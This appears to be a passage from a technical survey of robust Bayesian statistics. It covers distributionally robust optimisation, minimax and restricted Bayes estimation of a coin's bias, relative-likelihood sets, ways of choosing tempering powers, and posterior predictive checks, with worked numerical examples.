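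Dellaporta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the centre is no further from the true distribution than the best distribution in the model is, plus a margin that shrinks as 1/√n. If the radius is at least that distance plus the margin, the worst-case cost is an upper limit on the true expected cost. In newsvendor tests with 20 observations, the older Bayesian ambiguity sets did better on clean data, and the new method did better when 10% or 20% of the data were contaminated. When demand had two separate peaks in each of five dimensions, an MMD ball around the raw data did better in both mean and variance than the new method, whose model assumed one peak. The new method also takes longer to compute.

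### Equilibria and experiments

Some problems have several decision-makers whose losses depend on one another, so there is no single loss to minimise. Ma, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities*, extend Bayesian DRO to these equilibrium problems and test it on investment accounts that affect each other's returns. They model the data as a mixture of a few fixed distributions, such as returns in different market conditions, and use the posterior to decide how far the mixture's weights might be off. They prove that the solutions converge as data accumulate, assuming that the right mixture is available. Taking the worst case over the weights alone keeps the calculation small, but it gives no protection if the component distributions are wrong.

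In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) apply DRO to the choice of an experiment. They put a KL ball around the joint distribution of the parameter and the future measurements, and choose the experiment that is most informative in the worst case. The worst-case posterior is tempered. If each unit of divergence carries a penalty β, the likelihood is raised to the power β/(1 + β), so a penalty of 1 gives a power of one half.

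The ball around the joint distribution also contains notched models, but this opponent must choose a model before the data are observed. It cannot target the recorded values, so it does the most damage within its allowance by weakening the connection between the parameter and the data everywhere.

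## How much accuracy does robustness cost, and how is its level chosen?

Each remedy so far has a number that sets how cautious it is, such as the radius of a ball, the power on the likelihood or the share of a prior that could be wrong. More caution usually means less accuracy when the original assumptions were right. For a coin, we can calculate both the protection and the loss of accuracy exactly.

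### Average error and worst error

Suppose an analyst flips a coin n times, gets h heads and estimates θ, the chance of heads. If her prior is a beta distribution worth 2a imaginary flips, half of them heads, her estimate is (h + a)/(n + 2a). Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, finds the expected squared error of such estimates by adding the variance to the square of the bias. The variance is nθ(1 − θ)/(n + 2a)² and the bias is a(1 − 2θ)/(n + 2a), so the total is

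[a² + (n − 4a²) × θ(1 − θ)] / (n + 2a)²

A uniform prior has a = 1, so with 100 flips the error is [1 + 96θ(1 − θ)]/10,404. It is largest for a fair coin, at 25/10,404, or 0.00240. The average of θ(1 − θ) over the uniform prior is 1/6, so the average error is 17/10,404, or 0.00163.

If a is √n/2, which is 5 here, θ drops out of the formula and the error is 25/12,100, or 0.00207, for every coin. This is the minimax estimate, the one with the smallest possible worst-case error. A rule with a smaller worst-case error would also have an average error below 0.00207 under the same prior, but no rule can have a lower average error than the Bayesian estimate under its own prior.

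Switching from the uniform prior to the minimax estimate therefore cuts the worst error by 14% and raises the average error by 26%. The minimax estimate is the more accurate of the two only if θ lies between about 0.31 and 0.69. The terms of this exchange get worse as data accumulate:

| Flips | Cut in worst error | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 4% |
| 100 | 14% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 47% |

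The worst case also depends on the loss. Hoff notes that if we divide the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that errors count more when the coin nearly always lands the same way, the minimax estimate is the observed share of heads.

### Putting a cap on the worst case

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise between minimax and Bayes rules. The analyst caps the worst-case error at a chosen amount above the minimax value, then picks the rule within that cap that has the lowest average error under her best guess at a prior. Statisticians call this a *restricted Bayes* rule.

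Varying the weight of the prior in the coin example gives a simple version of this, again with 100 flips:

| Imaginary flips | Average error | Worst error | Rise in average | Cut in worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (uniform prior) | 0.00163 | 0.00240 | | |
| 4 | 0.00166 | 0.00231 | 2% | 4% |
| 6 | 0.00175 | 0.00222 | 7% | 7% |
| 8 | 0.00189 | 0.00214 | 15% | 11% |
| 10 (minimax) | 0.00207 | 0.00207 | 26% | 14% |

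An analyst who accepts a worst error 8% above the minimax value can use six imaginary flips. Hodges and Lehmann's method could do slightly better under the same cap because it searches all rules, not only those in the table. Moving away from the uniform prior sacrifices little accuracy at first and the most in the last steps.

The cap is closely related to ε-contamination. Suppose a share ε of the uniform prior could be replaced by any distribution, and the analyst must choose her rule before flipping. The most damaging contamination puts that whole share on the coin with the largest error, so her worst expected error is (1 − ε) times the average error plus ε times the largest error. Among the rules in the table, a = 1 + 1.5ε/(1 − ε) makes this total smallest. A contamination of 10% gives a = 1.17, which is close to the uniform prior's a = 1. A contamination of about 73% would be needed to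 justify the full minimax rule.

Protection is much more valuable when the prior is informative. Suppose experience suggests that the coin lands heads about 10% of the time, and the analyst gives this guess the weight of ten flips, one of them heads. Her average error under that prior is 0.00074, just over a third of the minimax error. Her error is largest if the coin always lands heads, when it reaches 0.0067, more than three times the minimax error. Halving the weight of the guess to five flips cuts the worst error by 59%, to 0.0028, and raises the average error by only 2%.

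An estimator that is very accurate when the true value is a favoured one can be very inaccurate when the true value is nearby. Hoff describes Hodges' estimator, which equals the average of n measurements unless that average is within n^(−1/4) of zero, in which case it equals zero. With 100 measurements of variance 1, its expected squared error is about 2% of the average's if the true mean is zero, but at least five times the average's if the true mean is 0.3. With 10,000 measurements, its error is at least 68 times the average's at the worst true mean.

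### A worst case chosen after the data arrive

Restricted Bayes rules average the error over datasets that the analyst might have seen but didn't. Hamze Bajgiran and colleagues ask why someone who already has her data should protect herself on average over all the others. Their method starts from the observed data and needs no prior:

1. Divide the likelihood of each θ by the highest likelihood of any θ. This ratio is the *relative likelihood*.
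2. Keep only the values of θ whose relative likelihood is at least α.
3. Play a game over the values that remain. An opponent chooses a probability distribution over them, and the analyst chooses an estimate to minimise the expected squared error.

They prove that the best estimate is the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the remaining values of the quantity of interest, and that the expected loss is the square of the ball's radius. For a single number, the ball is an interval and the estimate is its midpoint. The opponent does best by putting half the probability at each end, because any estimate other than the midpoint is further from one end.

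In one example, a coin lands heads four times and tails once. The likelihood θ⁴(1 − θ) is highest at θ = 0.8, where it equals 0.08192. With α = 0.15, the method keeps every θ whose likelihood is at least 0.15 × 0.08192 ≈ 0.0123. These values run from about 0.37 to 0.99, and the estimate is their midpoint, 0.68.

| α | Values kept | Estimate | Radius | Miss rate in large samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
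| 0.5 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 24% |
| 0.15 | 0.37 to 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.18 to 0.999 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.2% |

The estimate approaches the best-fitting value, 0.8, as α approaches 1. As α approaches 0, the method keeps everything and the estimate approaches 0.5, regardless of the results of the flips.

The miss rate is the highest probability, across all possible values of θ, that the method discards the true one. Hamze Bajgiran and colleagues suggest fixing an acceptable miss rate, such as 5%, and using the largest α that achieves it. The figures in the table hold only for large samples. With five flips, α = 0.15 has a miss rate of about 19%. For example, a coin that lands heads 68% of the time produces five heads in a row nearly 15% of the time, and the method then discards the true value because it keeps only values above 0.684.

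The threshold α also has to fall as the number of parameters rises. In large samples, a 5% miss rate requires an α of 0.15 with one parameter and about 0.0001 with ten. Using 0.15 with ten parameters would exclude the true parameter values 96% of the time.

This method avoids one cause of brittleness. Every value it keeps gives the data at least α times the highest likelihood, so updating can magnify a small change to a prior over those values by at most a factor of 1/α, or about 7 when α is 0.15. But the method still assumes the likelihood is correct. In the notched model from the brittleness theorems, the data are almost impossible for every θ below 0.999, so the method discards all of those values and gives an answer near the top of the range.

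The miss rate also differs from the probability of being wrong given the data. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of people with an illness and 4% of people without it. After a positive result, being healthy has a relative likelihood of 0.05, so with α = 0.15 the method rules it out. It wrongly does so for 4% of healthy people, which is within the stated 5%. But if 1% of the population is ill, 83% of those who test positive are healthy. An analyst who knows how rare the illness is would lose a lot of accuracy by ignoring that.

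### Ways to set the level

One way to set these numbers is to ask an expert. She can estimate how likely it is that her prior is badly wrong, and we can check that estimate against her record. If the truth fell outside her 95% ranges in 10 of 100 past cases, when about five misses would be expected, the contamination fraction should be at least about 5%. Few people have an opinion about a KL radius of 0.02, but an engineer can say whether the range it allowed around the machine's 10% chance of failure, 4.6% to 16.5%, is too wide.

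Analysts can also choose the radius for coverage, so that an interval or ball contains the truth at the stated rate. For coins and other data with finitely many outcomes, the relative likelihood of θ is exp(−n × D), where D is the KL divergence from the observed frequencies to θ. A likelihood threshold of α therefore gives a radius of log(1/α)/n. For one unknown probability and 95% coverage, the radius is about 1.92/n, so 0.02 is right if the 10% estimate came from about 96 machine-years of records. But a radius set this way shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, even though doubts about whether the model is right remain.

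*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* describes four methods for choosing the tempering power. The earlier analyst needs a power of 1/4 because she assumes a variance of 1 when it is 4. Suppose her prior for the mean is normal with variance 100.

- *Generalised posterior calibration* resamples the data many times and adjusts the power until the intervals have the right coverage, which gives about 1/4.
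- A method that matches the spread of the posterior to that of a bootstrap also gives 1/4.
- A method that matches the information the analyst expects to gain from an observation gives about 0.98.
- SafeBayes, which scores predictions, gives 1.

The last two leave her intervals about half as wide as they should be. In the paper's simulations, calibration generally gave the best coverage, though in some examples the model was too wrong for any of the four to fix.

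One power cannot suit every parameter, so calibration needs a specific target. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) tunes the power for one credible region and acknowledges that, when the model is wrong, "we have to choose which battles we want to win".

Choosing the level by *cross-validation*, which tests predictions on held-out data, can be unreliable. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once the posterior has concentrated, the power of the likelihood hardly affects predictions. For example, with 100 measurements and a flat prior, cutting the power from 1 to 1/4 doubles the width of the interval for the mean but raises the standard deviation of the prediction for the next measurement only from 1.005 to 1.02. In the paper's small-sample simulations, cross-validation mostly chose a power of zero or infinity.

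The result also limits what tempering can achieve. If the real variance is 4, the 95% interval for the next measurement contains that measurement about 68% of the time with a power of 1/4 and 67% with a power of 1. McLatchie and colleagues point out that their theorem does not cover coarsened posteriors, which never concentrate, and that tempering can still improve predictions in small samples.

For DRO, cross-validation can favour no robustness at all. In the newsvendor experiment with a wrong demand model, small balls raised the mean cost slightly, so a seller who chose the radius by average cost would pick zero and give up the 26% cut in variance. Held-out data are also unlikely to include the rare disaster she worries about.

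She could instead limit the loss she will accept, as Hodges and Lehmann do. A seller willing to pay 1% more on average could use the small balls. A level chosen this way is the easiest to explain to whoever bears the cost, but calculating it still requires a model of demand.

### Is one number easier to defend than a prior?

The original complaint about priors, that nobody can justify a precise one, also applies to these levels. In the five-flip example, a miss rate of 5% gives a large-sample threshold of 0.15 and an estimate of 0.68, while a miss rate of 1% gives a threshold of 0.036 and an estimate of 0.62. The flips don't determine which rate to use. Putting a prior on the level doesn't solve the problem, because that prior would need justifying too.

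Defenders can reply that one number is much easier to examine than a distribution. An analyst can try every reasonable value of α and publish the results in a short table, which she cannot do for every reasonable prior. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, a forum essay, argues that writing a prior down does not make its assumptions clear, because it can be very hard to understand how a prior behaves. The flat priors for 10,000 kinds of patient are an example, since together they implied near-certainty about the average survival rate.

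This reply is right about the number but omits the other choices the analyst has to make. The effect of a 10% contamination depended heavily on which shapes it could take, and the analyst had to choose those shapes as well as the prior at the centre. In DRO, she also has to choose a distance and the distribution at the centre of the ball.

A single level of robustness is therefore easier to defend when people agree on the rest of the setup and can see what the level means in practice, as with a cap on losses. It is harder to defend when they disagree about the shape of the set of priors or about the likelihood.

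### Coarser models

Another way to gain robustness is to use a less detailed model. Owhadi and colleagues suggested that coarse models are safer, and they think the amount of detail should depend on how much the analyst knows.

Suppose an engineer wants the probability that a measurement exceeds a limit three standard deviations above the mean. She could fit a normal curve and calculate the probability from it, or she could just count how many measurements exceeded the limit, which is like estimating a coin's chance of heads from a series of flips. If the normal curve is right, counting needs about 12 times as many measurements to reach the same accuracy.

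Now suppose that 1% of the measurements are three times as noisy as the rest. The true probability is about 0.0024, but the normal curve gives 0.00135 however much data she collects. The count is unbiased but has a larger random error. The wrong normal curve still has the smaller expected squared error until she has about 2,000 measurements, after which the count is better.

Counting also protects against notches, because there are only two outcomes. But changing each distribution by 0.001 can still move the answer by about 0.001, which is large compared with the true probability of 0.0024.

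### Checking the model's predictions

Analysts can also test a model instead of making the inference robust to its errors. In a *posterior predictive check*, the analyst uses the fitted model to simulate new datasets and compares them with the real one. Owhadi and colleagues recommend comparing features related to the quantity of interest. They also observe that many successful uses of Bayesian inference seem to involve an outside, non-Bayesian check on performance.

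Whether the check finds the problem depends on the feature compared. In the engineer's example, simulated averages would match the real average because the normal curve was fitted to match it. Looking for measurements more than five standard deviations from the mean works much better, but only with enough data. A set of 10,000 real measurements would contain about eight such values, while a set of 10,000 simulated from a normal curve would contain any less than 1% of the time. A set of 100 real measurements has about an 8% chance of containing one, so the check would usually miss the problem.

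Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, set the tempering power with a posterior predictive check. They choose the smallest power at which the check's p-value is at least some cut-off, such as 0.10. The method gave promising results in a complex model of how word meanings change over time.

But it fails in some of the simplest models. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) studies regressions with normal noise. If the analyst assumes a fixed variance and uses a flat prior, the fitted line is the same for every power. The check compares the data's distances from that line with the assumed noise, so its p-value is also the same for every power. If she assumes a variance of 1 when it is 4, then with enough data the check would reject every power, including the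 1/4 that she needs.

If the variance is unknown and has a standard reference prior, Le proves that the p-value depends only on the power, the number of observations and the number of coefficients, so the observed values don't affect which power is chosen. With 80 observations and three coefficients, the method always selected 0.1, the smallest power on its list. The resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from an ordinary posterior.

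An informative prior makes the p-value depend on the data again, but Le warns that the p-value then mostly reflects conflict between the prior and the data rather than errors in the model. With a reference prior, the p-values require no data, so Le suggests calculating them before fitting anything. If none falls below the cut-off, the check cannot help the analyst choose.
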